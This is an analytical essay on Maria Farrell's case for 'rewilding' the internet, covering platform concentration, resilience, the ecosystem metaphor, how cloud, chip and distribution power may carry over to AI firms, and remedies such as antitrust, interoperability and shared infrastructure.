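# Maria Farrell on Platform Concentration and the Political Economy of AI Firms

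## Who Maria Farrell is and how she explains concentrated power on the internet

Maria Farrell is an Irish writer and speaker on technology policy. She argues that a few companies have taken control of infrastructure that everyone on the internet depends on, and that governments should help to break their hold. Her subject is political economy, the study of how ownership, markets and political power shape one another, and she came to it through policy jobs. RIPE Labs' profile *Maria Farrell* lists more than twenty years of policy work, including at the World Bank, the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN, which coordinates domain names). She also writes at the group blog Crooked Timber. Her best-known text is *We Need To Rewild The Internet* (2024), an essay for the magazine Noema that she wrote with Robin Berjon, a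 technologist who has worked on web standards. In ecology, rewilding means giving natural processes room to rebuild a damaged habitat; Farrell and Berjon use the word for bringing diversity and competition back to internet infrastructure. In a 2025 Privacy International podcast, *Rewilding the Internet with Maria Farrell*, she said that she now does the project's writing and Berjon does the building.

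NEXT Conference's speaker page, *Maria Farrell*, announced her book on the subject, *Rewild the Internet: This is How We Resist Big Tech*, for late 2026 in the United States and Britain. As of early December 2026, no publisher's listing, review or notice of release has turned up, so its publication is unconfirmed. An earlier PublicSpaces page from 2025, also titled *Maria Farrell*, called the book *Rewild and Resist*. The only description of its contents is Farrell's own, from the Privacy International podcast. She said the book would go through the internet layer by layer, with a chapter on networks in wartime, and that she wanted it to offer more than another diagnosis.

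### From open network to enclosure

The essay's explanation of concentrated power begins with how engineers built the internet. Engineers use the word "stack" for the layers of hardware, networks, software and services that a digital product depends on, from undersea cables at the bottom to apps at the top. The early designers kept the stack's main functions separate so that the network would survive damage and anyone could connect to it and build on it. Farrell and Berjon acknowledge that today's tech giants grew from that open core.

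Farrell and Berjon focus on what the winners did afterwards. For about a decade before 2024, they say, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expanded down into the infrastructure. They bought other companies, built private networks, including undersea cables that Google and Meta own themselves, and brought functions that used to sit in different layers into a single corporate silo. This vertical integration, in which one firm owns several successive layers of the stack, tends to create chokepoints, which are layers or services that others must use and that one or a few firms control. Farrell and Berjon call the whole process enclosure, the old word for fencing off common land. American competition authorities mostly did not intervene, because they looked for harm in consumer prices and many of the services were free.

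Payments can link layers as firmly as ownership. Search companies pay browser makers to set their search engine as the default, and few people change it. So Firefox, which competes with Google's own browser, depends largely on income from sending its users to Google.

Farrell and Berjon object to more than the giants' size. They claim that enclosure prevents newcomers from growing as the giants did, because the giants needed open layers to grow and now largely control those layers. They draw on Leslie Daigle, an internet engineer who once chaired the Internet Architecture Board. She warned in a 2019 policy brief that consolidation was making the network more rigid at every layer, contrary to the founding principle that it should have no "permanent favorites".

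A newcomer can still win a huge audience. TikTok, which the essay lists among the walled gardens, became one well into the decade of enclosure. But it reaches most phones through app stores that Apple and Google control, and that dependence is closer to what Farrell and Berjon have in mind.

Their evidence for concentration is a list of world market shares as of April 2024. They present the pattern as a series of near-global duopolies:

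| Layer | Firms | Share, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile operating systems | Google, Apple | over 99% |
| Email clients | Apple, Google | nearly 90% |
| Browsers | Google, Apple | almost 85% |
| Search | Google | 84% (Microsoft 3%) |
| Desktop operating systems | Microsoft, Apple | over 80% |
| Phones | Apple, Samsung | slightly over 50% |
| Domain name requests | Google, Cloudflare | around 50% |

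"Duopoly" fits some rows better than others. Search is close to a monopoly, while half of all phones come from companies outside the top two. The numbers are also old. Heather Burns (2026), in *Rewilding the Web, Maria's Version*, quotes a description of an Edinburgh workshop on rewilding the web, in which the organisers still gave Google 84% of searches in 2026. That figure is the same as the essay's and was very probably copied from it rather than measured again.

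Market share is also limited as evidence because it shows a firm's size, but not how the firm grew or whether it has blocked anyone. Cloudflare is in the table but is not one of the four companies that the essay accuses of enclosure. At least one of these chokepoints, then, formed around a specialist that became widely used because it did its job well.

### Why concentration might make the network fragile

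On 21 October 2016, dozens of large American websites stopped responding, including Airbnb, PayPal, CNN and the New York Times. All were customers of Dyn, which ran part of the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. Attackers had infected tens of thousands of household devices with malicious software and used them to send Dyn more queries than it could handle. Farrell and Berjon write that the sites probably all had backup plans but went down anyway because one service in one layer of the internet had failed.

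They pair Dyn with an older case from the internet pioneer David Clark. In July 2001 a freight train carrying flammable chemicals derailed and burned in the Howard Street Tunnel in Baltimore. WorldCom, then America's second-largest long-distance phone company, had prepared for accidents by spreading its traffic over several fibre networks, but the narrow local terrain had led all of them through the same tunnel. WorldCom had redundancy, meaning spare copies, but not diversity, because the copies shared a weakness. This distinction is the most useful idea in the essay's treatment of resilience, and it does not come from ecology.

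Both cases support a narrower conclusion than the one Farrell and Berjon draw. Dyn was not a tech giant, and Amazon was among the customers its outage affected. Nobody had monopolised the Howard Street Tunnel. Each time, something that many users shared failed, and shared dependence can arise under any pattern of ownership. Breaking up Google in 2015 would not have kept Dyn online in 2016. The essay also reports the big providers' reply that they have more money and skill for fending off attacks than a small operator does. Farrell and Berjon answer that size makes big providers tempting targets and possible single points of failure. Both points are true, but only outage rates for large and small providers could settle which effect is bigger, and the essay doesn't give any.

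Farrell has kept adding examples. Web Directions' *Maria Farrell*, the blurb for her 2024 keynote, cites that year's CrowdStrike failure, when a faulty security update crashed Windows computers around the world. It fits her thesis better than Dyn does, because the widespread use of one operating system with one security product let the damage spread so far.

The most telling case may be Fastly, a company that delivers web content on behalf of other sites. When it failed in 2021 and took well-known websites offline, its share price went up. Investors had just learned how many customers could not do without it. A firm can therefore be secure even when its users are vulnerable to its failures, which helps explain an apparent conflict in the research. Elena Rovenskaya, a mathematician who models digital markets, told the Edinburgh workshop that platform companies are surprisingly robust because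 their partners cooperate and compete with them at the same time. *Rewilding the Web* (2026), a participant's report, summarises the talk. Robust here means hard to dislodge, so her claim is consistent with outages like Fastly's.

### Plantations and forests

Farrell's ecological language predates the essay. In *Your platform is not an ecosystem* (2022), a post at Crooked Timber, she attacked companies for calling their products an ecosystem, as Google does with everything connected to Android. She wrote that the word suggests competition and choice, but companies apply it to designed environments with a single owner. She proposed "plantation" as the honest term, meaning a hierarchical, exploitative estate that grows one crop, which for Google is data for advertising. She also intended the word's overtones of colonialism and coerced labour, and applied them to Amazon's warehouses and its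 terms for outside sellers.

She then set out three ways in which platforms differ from living systems. One is diversity, since a healthy habitat has many species while a plantation has large numbers of only one or two. She counted two or perhaps three dominant content distribution networks (companies that store copies of websites close to their users) and a couple of DNS providers on the internet in the United States. She compared the rage and disinformation on social media to the algal blooms that fertiliser run-off causes in rivers, where one organism multiplies until it has used up the oxygen.

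Ecosystems and platforms differ in who keeps the value they produce. Food and energy circulate among the organisms in an ecosystem, whereas a platform's owner takes the proceeds out. The owner reduces the interactions between users to a few simple kinds in order to collect data and sell advertisements. Farrell says the owner leaves everybody else to deal with the social harms, from image-based abuse to damaged democracies.

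The contrast in control bears most directly on competition. No organism runs a forest, and even a predator is limited by its rivals, territory and prey, whereas an app store has an owner who sets the terms on which apps compete and takes a share of the revenue. Farrell calls this ritual competition, like that of a tame opposition party. She adds that platform owners can use lobbying, acquisitions and funding for academics to remove the limits a predator would face.

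The Noema essay traces its plantation comparison to late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials began replacing mixed forests with straight rows of a single species. Local people had relied on the old forests for food, grazing and medicine, but the state wanted timber, and rows were easy to count and harvest. Labourers with simple instructions replaced skilled foresters. The first crop made fortunes. The replanted forests then did badly, because the first crop had used up soil that the old forest had enriched over millennia, and because trees of one age and species fell together to storms, insects and disease. Farrell and Berjon take the episode from *Seeing Like a State*, in which the political anthropologist James C. Scott used it to show what happens when authorities simplify something in order to manage it. They compare the varied early internet to the old forest and suggest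 that the boom of the 2010s "may have been" the one good harvest.

Farrell and Berjon write that the disaster was bad enough to give German a new word, *Waldsterben*, or forest death. The word is much better known from West Germany in the early 1980s, when the public feared that air pollution was killing the forests. Their only source for linking it to monoculture is Scott. The etymology should not count as evidence against single-species planting, but the case against such planting does not depend on it.

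### How far the analogy holds

Within days, readers at Crooked Timber found weak spots in Farrell's argument. Greg R, who works in software, said that people in the trade use "ecosystem" for the outside companies that sell products and consulting around a platform, which is more or less correct usage. The business sense dates to 1993, when Moore coined "business ecosystem." Another reader, Aardvark Cheeselog, defended using the term for a platform together with the work of an independent community of developers, but only if the platform's owner leaves the developers free. That condition excludes an app store with a gatekeeper, so even if this defense of the word is right, most of Farrell's point holds.

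Researchers who took the ecosystem metaphor seriously also worried about monoculture well before Farrell did. *The ABC of Digital Business Ecosystems* (2010) describes a healthy system as one with a few dominant species and many rare ones that can take over if conditions change. It warns that in an unhealthy system, one dominant player produces a monoculture.

The Yellowstone story is less well supported. Farrell used it in 2022 to show how value arises from relations between species. In her account, wolves came back and kept the elk moving, willows recovered along the rivers, beavers built dams, and fish and songbirds benefited. A commenter named Christine replied that this is a popular exaggeration of a few changes in one part of the park's northern range, and that scientists still dispute both the changes and the methods for measuring them. She thought the messier reality would have served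 Farrell better. That seems right, since a tidy chain of effects from a single intervention is an odd way to illustrate an argument about unpredictable complexity.

Farrell's understanding of ecology has since changed. In the 2022 post she pictured rabbit and fox populations rising and falling in an endless, regular wave. By the time of the 2025 podcast she had learned, to her surprise, that there is no "balance of nature" and that ecosystems settle for a while and then shift again. Farrell and Berjon had already acknowledged in their essay that restoration can go wrong. At Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch reserve of about twenty square miles, managers brought in cattle and ponies to stand in for extinct grazers. There were no predators, and a planned corridor to another reserve did not happen. The herds outgrew their winter food, the public watched animals starve, and from 2018 government agencies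 culled or removed them. Farrell and Berjon conclude that the site was too small and too cut off. They do not apply this lesson to the internet explicitly, but it casts doubt on the hope that small, unconnected alternatives will grow into a new system on their own.

Most of the argument doesn't depend on the forest analogy. The concentration can be measured, and a competition lawyer can examine acquisitions, private networks and payments for default placement as ordinary business conduct. The Dyn outage was widespread because many sites depended on the same company.

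The essay's forecast does depend on its comparison with forests. "When we simplify complex systems, we destroy them" is a generalisation from German forestry, but websites can adapt in ways that trees can't. A website that lost its only DNS provider in 2016 could hire a second one the next morning. Even *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025), a sympathetic paper by computer scientists, is more hopeful than the essay. It cites the essay with approval and calls for a shake-up before the network becomes too rigid, but expresses "a fundamental optimism" that the internet can resist becoming a single monoculture.

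The Edinburgh organisers raise a harder problem for the enclosure argument in the workshop description that Burns reproduces. They ask how the monopolies arose if decentralisation was enough for a flourishing system. The monopolies grew out of the open internet, so restoring its openness and then stepping back could start the same process again. Georgie Newson, a doctoral student who spoke at the workshop, preferred "rewilding" to "self-organisation" for this reason, since rewilding openly involves continuous, deliberate intervention. The essay praises rewilding for stepping back, but it also calls for governments to use the law aggressively against the largest firms, and only this second approach answers the organisers' question.

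## How control of chips, cloud, data and distribution carries over to AI

Farrell has published little about AI. In the Noema essay, Farrell and Berjon put AI companies last in a list of infrastructures that need more variety, and they return to the subject in one paragraph. They write that regulators in Washington and Brussels now say they have learned from the internet's concentration and will not let it happen again with AI. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, then head of antitrust at the Justice Department, who were looking for chokepoints in six parts of the AI stack: processing chips, datasets, computing capacity, algorithm innovation, distribution platforms and user interfaces. Farrell and Berjon call this "potentially good news" for people who do not want the tech giants' dominance "grandfathered into our AI future".

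That endorses an investigation, but Farrell and Berjon assume the danger that AI will concentrate rather than argue for it. They then ask enforcers to apply the same method to the internet's less visible layers, so the essay uses AI as the model for how to treat the internet. Anyone who wants to extend the enclosure argument from the internet to AI has to supply most of the steps.

Few fuller statements by Farrell have turned up. She did not discuss AI in Conffab's recording of *Rewilding the Internet*, a talk in Australia in late 2024, or in a second talk there around the same time. Most of what she has said comes from the Privacy International podcast of August 2025. When Gus Hosein, the organisation's director, asked her whether AI summaries in search had finished off the web she wanted to rewild, she said she was not sure.

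Farrell was surer about what the companies want. People have used platforms, however bad, to reach other people, but she thinks the companies want each person to deal directly with them, through a chatbot and machine-made content. The companies scrape writers' and artists' work and cut the link between making something and being paid for it. Farrell had gone a year without sending a newsletter, partly because she knew her work was "getting ripped off". She found it hard to see a way back once the companies had enclosed everything, but she also wondered whether they had invested so much capital in AI that they were throwing away their own business model.

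Farrell commented on the lower layers only once, in response to the chief executive of Nvidia, the chip designer. He had argued that his company provides basic infrastructure and so must be free to sell to China. She replied that societies usually regulate infrastructure heavily, as they do utilities, and nationalise it when they need to.

Farrell's best test for AI comes from the second Australian talk, where she was not discussing AI. She told an audience of web developers that on the early internet, controlling one layer did not let a company control the others. The test for AI is whether controlling any of Khan and Kanter's six layers lets a company control the others.

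### Six layers and who holds them

Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run large AI models. When orders exceed supply, it can influence which cloud companies and developers grow. It can also finance its own customers, as it did by investing in CoreWeave, a newer company that rents out computing power for AI. Google and Amazon have responded by designing their own chips. This makes them less dependent on Nvidia, but it helps startups less, because they would have to rent those chips from Google or Amazon.

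The argument is strongest for computing capacity, or compute. Developers need it to train a model and then for inference, the work of answering each request. A young company has to pay for training before it earns any revenue, so it needs a backer with money or machines. Farrell and Berjon put the combined share of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure at over half of the world's cloud market in April 2024.

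The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made the fullest version of the case in spring 2025. It argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google gain however the technology develops. They control the supply of compute if it stays scarce, and if models become cheaper to run, their costs fall and people use AI more, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also predicted this growth in use, saying that AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of".

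The argument deserves some suspicion because it reaches the same conclusion from opposite evidence. It leaves out a third possibility, that the companies build more data centres than customers will pay for and are left with idle buildings and debt. That risk is no longer remote. Reuters (2026), in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. Borrowing on that scale keeps almost every newcomer out of the business, but it also means the incumbents could lose a great deal.

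Datasets are harder for one company to control. The large developers have all drawn on the open web, so it gives none of them much of an edge. A company gains an edge from material that only it holds, such as the photos and videos on Facebook and Instagram. AI Now expects Meta to use AI to label every purchasable item in them and sell advertising based on those labels. Farrell observes that people are retreating from the open web into Discord and Telegram groups. If people publish less in the open, new developers will have less to scrape, while the companies that host private conversations will hold more exclusive data. That could concentrate control of data further, though Farrell has not drawn that conclusion herself.

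A company can't easily control the AI market through better algorithms, because researchers change employers and publish papers, and competitors can train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. AI Now reports a growing consensus that models are becoming commodities. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released a model that was comparable to OpenAI's latest but had needed a fraction of the compute. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. AI Now argues that this happened because cheap models favour companies that own the products, the data centres and the routes to customers. The reasoning is sound, although one day of trading is weak evidence for it.

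The old tech giants' advantage is plainest in distribution. Google has put its Gemini model into search, which it dominates, and is adding AI tools to its email and office software. Microsoft is pushing its Copilot assistant to businesses that already rely on its software, along with security features that require a premium Azure subscription. Adding AI to existing products works much like the default placement Google buys in other companies' browsers, except that Google doesn't have to pay to put Gemini on its own search page.

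Yet a newcomer has done best at the user interface, the layer that Farrell worries about most. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so OpenAI's lead is larger than the gap between these figures. OpenAI built that audience without a dominant phone system, browser or search engine to push people towards it. Google's control of search and phones probably helped its app gain 350 million users in a year. In 2025 AI Now wrote of "little market demand" for AI and thought OpenAI unlikely to make money from its audience. The claim about demand now looks wrong, but user numbers alone cannot show whether OpenAI can make money from those users.

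### Following the money behind ChatGPT

The contracts between developers and cloud companies are mostly private. AI Now pieced together the terms between OpenAI and Microsoft from press reports, Microsoft's announcements and a study by Federal Trade Commission staff. The terms date from spring 2025 and the two companies have renegotiated since, but the terms show how a company that controls one layer can earn income from the next.

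Microsoft takes $20 of every $100 that ChatGPT's users pay OpenAI, as its share of revenue. OpenAI also buys much of the computing that runs ChatGPT from Microsoft, whose services cost it more than $1 billion a year. Microsoft therefore earns money from OpenAI as both an investor and a supplier. When demand exceeds the capacity of its own data centres, Microsoft rents more from CoreWeave. CoreWeave, which Nvidia partly owns, fills its data centres with Nvidia's chips. The financial documents for CoreWeave's 2025 share listing showed that it had heavy debts and depended almost completely on large technology companies such as Microsoft, with which it is supposed to compete.

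Money also flows from suppliers to their customers. Microsoft gave OpenAI cloud services at a fraction of their cost, and in return OpenAI committed to spending billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia invested in a company that buys its chips. People call this circular financing. Suppliers have always lent to their customers, and there is nothing improper in that, but it makes the accounts hard to read. Some of a supplier's sales are its own money coming back, so they overstate outside demand. If users stopped paying, it would hurt every company in the chain at once. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the report that Reuters covered.

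AI Now concludes that Microsoft can recoup its investment through these payments even if OpenAI disappoints. That is partly right, but Microsoft has to pay for the chips and electricity used to provide the cloud service, so only the margin on cloud payments goes towards recovering its investment. A dollar of revenue share is worth more to Microsoft than a dollar of cloud payments because it costs almost nothing to collect.

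The terms also let Microsoft keep access to OpenAI's intellectual property and required other businesses that wanted to build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface to do so on Azure. But OpenAI had power over Microsoft too. Its board could invoke a clause that would shut Microsoft out of OpenAI's most advanced technology, and OpenAI officials had reportedly proposed using it. OpenAI had also won the right to buy computing elsewhere and was planning new servers with Oracle. AI Now says the relationship has moved from exclusivity to mutual dependence, a more careful claim than its broader one that "the house always wins".

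### Rivals or dependants

The best evidence against extending Farrell's argument to AI is the list of companies that make the best models. As of December 2026 these are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google is among the four companies that Farrell and Berjon accuse of enclosing the internet. The other three, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, had data centres, cash and enormous numbers of customers, but they do not lead. This would be very hard to explain if control of the lower layers decided who led in AI. It is evidence against the idea that the same companies will control AI, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a few companies will, since only three lead now.

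Even those three face competition from open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. A business that uses one can move it to a cheaper host or run it on its own machines, and the developer cannot take back downloaded copies. So the leaders can charge a high price only for what the free models cannot yet do.

AI Now answered this argument when DeepSeek's model appeared. It said that frontier work still takes vast amounts of compute, as do models that reason at length before they answer. It added that DeepSeek was widely believed to have distilled its model from one of OpenAI's. American security agencies have since accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). But if followers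 keep up through distillation, that supports the opposing argument at least as much, because a lead that competitors can copy within months is a weak chokepoint. AI Now's point about the cloud is stronger. Few users of an open-weight model own enough hardware to run it at scale, so most will rent it, probably from the same cloud companies. Alibaba, which makes open models and is another of the six accused companies, is itself a cloud giant.

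Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, thinks AI could reverse the platforms' takeover of the web. In *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web* (2026), he recalls learning to make web pages in the 1990s by copying and altering the source code of sites he admired. That ended when web pages became too complicated for casual tinkerers and platforms such as Facebook offered them a bigger audience for less effort. Masnick believes that coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software from a plain description, can reverse both changes. On a Saturday he spent mostly building a fence, an agent built him a video conferencing system with features he had wanted for years, and he has since used it for staff meetings.

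The example is good evidence about the technical barrier but poor evidence about the platforms, because a staff meeting needs only the staff. Masnick himself writes that centralisation, not complexity alone, killed amateur web building. People moved to Facebook because other people were there, and an agent that can write the code for a social network can't bring their friends to it.

Masnick recommends Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity, which belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Cursor, which SpaceX bought and renamed Grok Build, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (2026) by DevOps.com. In her talk on Conffab, Farrell quoted the poet Audre Lorde's line that "the master's tools will not dismantle the master's house". She was talking about social media, but the objection also applies to AI tools owned by these companies. Masnick could fairly reply that a Facebook page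 disappears if Facebook removes it, whereas software that an agent wrote for him keeps working after he cancels the agent. He will need an agent again when the software breaks, but he can choose a different one.

The disagreement comes down to whether OpenAI, Anthropic and the other new developers are the incumbents' rivals or their dependants. AI Now treats their deals with large companies as one pattern, but the deals differ a good deal:

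| Developer | Large partner | Relationship in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Google | Owned by Google |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 20% of revenue to Microsoft; access for outside developers only on Azure; free to buy compute elsewhere |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google | Investment from both |
| Mistral | Microsoft | $16 million investment |

DeepMind does not compete with Google, and a $16 million investment gives an investor little influence over Mistral. Anthropic has two backers that compete with each other, which gives it bargaining power that OpenAI lacked while its partnership was exclusive. Shares also give investors less influence if they carry few votes, and under Anthropic's 2026 filing to go public, its founders and a trust keep control.

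OpenAI's cloud arrangements have become less exclusive, which is some evidence of independence. But a contractual right to use other providers is not enough to establish it, because a developer that has promised one cloud company billions of dollars of spending can use another only with whatever money it has left.

If AI developers can easily move their models between clouds, the cloud companies lose their hold on them. Developers in turn lose their hold on users who can easily switch models. AI Now's view would be best supported if users could switch freely but developers could not. Developers would then have to cut their prices while their computing bills stayed the same, and the profit would go to the cloud companies. Open-weight models make this outcome more likely in one respect, because they give users alternatives without giving developers any new supplier of compute.

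Profits would be the most direct evidence of whether AI developers are rivals to their large suppliers or dependent on them, provided that profits were measured separately at each layer, after each company had paid its suppliers. If OpenAI and Anthropic come to earn durable profits while paying market prices for compute, they are rivals, whoever their early backers were, but needing continual new money from the companies they pay the most would make them dependants, however good their models. This is difficult to check from published accounts, because a large cloud company can report its AI business together with ordinary storage and hosting, and a backer's discount makes a developer's costs look low.

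## Her remedies: antitrust, interoperability and public alternatives

Farrell and Berjon want governments to use the law to break the largest firms' hold on infrastructure and then "rush in to fill the gaps" with shared and public services. They would not wait for company accounts to show who depends on whom. They proposed this in April 2024 for the internet as a whole. Farrell has not said how it would work for AI, beyond her remark about regulating or nationalising infrastructure.

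### Antitrust and the price test

Farrell and Berjon describe American antitrust law as beginning as a defence of democracy against the men who controlled oil, steel and the railways. They trace the tradition to Louis Brandeis, the lawyer and later Supreme Court justice who thought concentrated private power was dangerous regardless of its effect on prices. On the Privacy International podcast, Farrell called the first laws "a defensive play" by governments whose survival the robber barons threatened. The Sling, a site critical of monopolies, says the Sherman Act of 1890 was meant for the "preservation of our democratic political and social institutions". That phrase comes from a 1958 Supreme Court opinion, so it is better evidence of how judges once read the Act than of why Congress passed it.

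In the 1970s, economists and lawyers of the Chicago School argued that the state should step in only when a monopoly raises consumer prices, and Reagan-era judges adopted this rule. The rule misses free services because users give up personal data instead of money, so a court looking for an overcharge will not find one. Farrell and Berjon blame the rule for letting the tech giants buy competitors and suppliers for two decades.

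This claim is a little too strong, because judges who apply the consumer test can also count worse quality and less innovation as harm. In August 2024, four months after the essay appeared, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, even though search is free to users. Enforcers have had much more trouble with the remedies that follow such a finding.

Farrell and Berjon want remedies that even activist regulators had avoided. One is structural separation, a legal order that splits a company's business lines into separate firms. Their precedent is AT&T, which gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 so that it could no longer use them against long-distance rivals. Several of those companies later merged back together. A non-discrimination duty keeps the company intact but requires it to offer competitors the same terms as its own divisions. Common-carrier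 status goes further by requiring a company to serve everyone who asks, as railways must. Farrell and Berjon would consider it for search and social media, though they admit that most people find the idea too extreme. Tim Wu, who advised President Biden on competition, discusses a similar list on the University of Chicago podcast *Capitalisn't*.

### Three breakups refused

The officials whom the essay praised have left their posts, Jonathan Kanter at the Justice Department in December 2024 and Lina Khan at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the next month. President Trump revoked Biden's 2021 competition order in August 2025. The new administration still continued the big cases, but the courts rejected the breakups. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the agencies' record at 0–3, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

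| Case | Breakup the agencies wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google search | Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused, September 2025 |
| Meta | Sale of Instagram and WhatsApp | Case rejected, November 2025 |
| Google advertising technology | Sale of its ad exchange | Refused, September 2026 |

The search ruling matters most for AI. Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for its search engine, browser, voice assistant and Gemini app. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI developers. He was lenient partly because he thought chatbots had begun to threaten Google in a way that no search engine had. Mihir Kshirsagar doubts this in an analysis that ProMarket's *Digital Economy* page summarises, arguing that chatbot startups still face Google's advantages in scale, distribution, defaults, data and access to content. ChatGPT's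 audience suggests that distribution is less of a barrier than he thinks, though having users does not give a chatbot company a search index.

Google may still pay to be the default search engine, as long as the deal is not exclusive. Mehta reasoned that banning the payments would badly hurt the companies that depend on them, including Mozilla. Farrell and Berjon had pointed out a year and a half earlier that a remedy restoring competition in search would take away the browsers' main income. State enforcers have asked the appeals court for a ban, arguing that Google otherwise stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the monopoly finding overturned. The two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ,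 Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

In the Meta case, Judge James Boasberg asked whether the company had a monopoly at the time of his ruling, not when it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. He found that it did not, because TikTok and YouTube were competing for the same attention. The FTC appealed in January 2026. If the ruling stands, an enforcer who waits a decade to challenge an acquisition may find that the market has changed too much to prove a monopoly, which supports Farrell and Berjon's view that prevention works best.

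Preventing mergers has drawbacks too. They cite Amazon's abandoned purchase of iRobot, the robot vacuum maker, as a sign of regulators' new vigour. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer. Nobody can know how it would have fared under Amazon, but it did not remain the independent competitor that regulators hoped to protect.

### Interoperability, with and without permission

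Interoperability is the ability of rival products to work together, so that users can switch or mix them. Farrell gives the example of email, where a message from Gmail reaches a ProtonMail user because both services follow the same protocol. She thinks social media "can and should work like that". A person could then leave Facebook without losing touch with everyone who stayed.

Governments can order interoperability. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and one of these duties requires WhatsApp to open its messaging to smaller services that ask. Farrell and Berjon value Europe's experience partly because regulators have learned about evasion from it. The European Commission also fined Apple and Meta a total of 700 million euros in April 2025, as cited in a sceptical law article, *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy* (Barnett,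 2026).

The European Commission's first moves on AI began in November 2025, when it started investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. In January 2026 it opened proceedings on what Google must do to give rival AI services the Android features that Gemini uses, and on whether chatbot providers may have Google's search data. It planned to finish the Google proceedings in six months and the cloud inquiries in about a year, but the outcomes are unconfirmed as of early December 2026. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, a paper from the industry group ACT, complains that some European officials want to extend the law formally to AI and cloud "despite no clear market failure".

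The other kind of interoperability, which the writer Cory Doctorow calls competitive compatibility, or "comcom", needs no order. A newcomer connects its product to an established one without the maker's permission, by reverse engineering, bots or scraping. The messaging program Pidgin, for example, once let people manage their Yahoo, AIM and Skype accounts in one window, according to KQED's review of Doctorow's book on the subject. Computer-access laws and copyright rules against breaking digital locks have since made such tools legally dangerous. Doctorow argues that breaking up a giant may take decades, while compatible products can immediately start to reduce the money it spends on defending its position.

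Farrell and Berjon's best detailed example of law and technology working together is the Global Privacy Control (GPC). California's 2018 privacy act gave people the right to refuse the sale or sharing of their data through an automatic signal, but did not define the signal. A group of technologists, including Berjon, wrote a specification for it. The browser sends a short message with each page request, and the website has to treat it as a refusal. In July 2021 the state's attorney general told businesses covered by the act to honour the signal, and the next year the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in a settlement partly over its failure to do so.

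The essay acknowledges that Chrome and Safari did not send the signal. California's law applied to websites but not to the browsers almost everyone uses to reach them. A second state law, signed in October 2025, requires browser makers to offer a setting that sends such a signal from January 2027. GPC shows that a legislature can make an open standard binding without writing the technical details. Its effect on competition is less certain. The rule restricts passing data to other companies, so a large company that collects plenty of data on its own sites may lose less than a small firm that buys data.

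### Shared infrastructure and a way to pay for it

An internet exchange point is a place where networks swap traffic. Each network runs a line to shared equipment and sends data directly to the others, usually at little or no cost, without having to negotiate a contract with every other network or pay a larger carrier to relay the data. Many exchanges are non-profit associations of their members. Farrell and Berjon offer them as proof that competitors can run shared infrastructure together.

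Their theory comes from Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for studying how people manage shared resources. She found that users often work hard to look after a resource, without an authority to compel them, if they understand the problem, know who else is involved and can build trust. Farrell and Berjon mention Maine lobster fishermen and water companies in California. The Californian case is less spontaneous than they make it sound, because the water users sued one another and wrote their agreements under a court's supervision. That suits Farrell and Berjon's programme, in which law comes first and self-organisation follows.

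Exchange points don't prevent concentration, however. Google and Meta connect to them too, and much of the traffic a small provider exchanges cheaply there may be with a few large companies. An exchange point keeps one layer open but doesn't change who dominates the layers above it.

The essay's other public measures are less detailed. Farrell and Berjon want support for community networks, which local people build and run. They also want publicly funded research on concentration, with open results. They say universities should refuse tech companies' money because it always comes with conditions. They ask for procurement that favours competition but don't propose rules for it. Caitlin, who co-hosts the Privacy International podcast, described the problem such rules would have to solve: a supplier such as Palantir offers a government its software for a pound, then charges hundreds of millions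 once the data is too hard to move. If officials had to estimate the cost of leaving before they signed, they would see how expensive the offer could become.

Farrell and Berjon propose a levy on search engines, under open international oversight, to pay for browsers and similar infrastructure. They regard Google's payments for default placement as already being a secret private tax. They don't specify a rate, but a 1% levy on Google's search revenue, for example, would have raised about $2.25 billion in 2025, when that revenue was roughly $225 billion. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had an income of about $650 million in 2023, most of it from Google. The levy could replace all of that income and leave over two-thirds of the money for other infrastructure.

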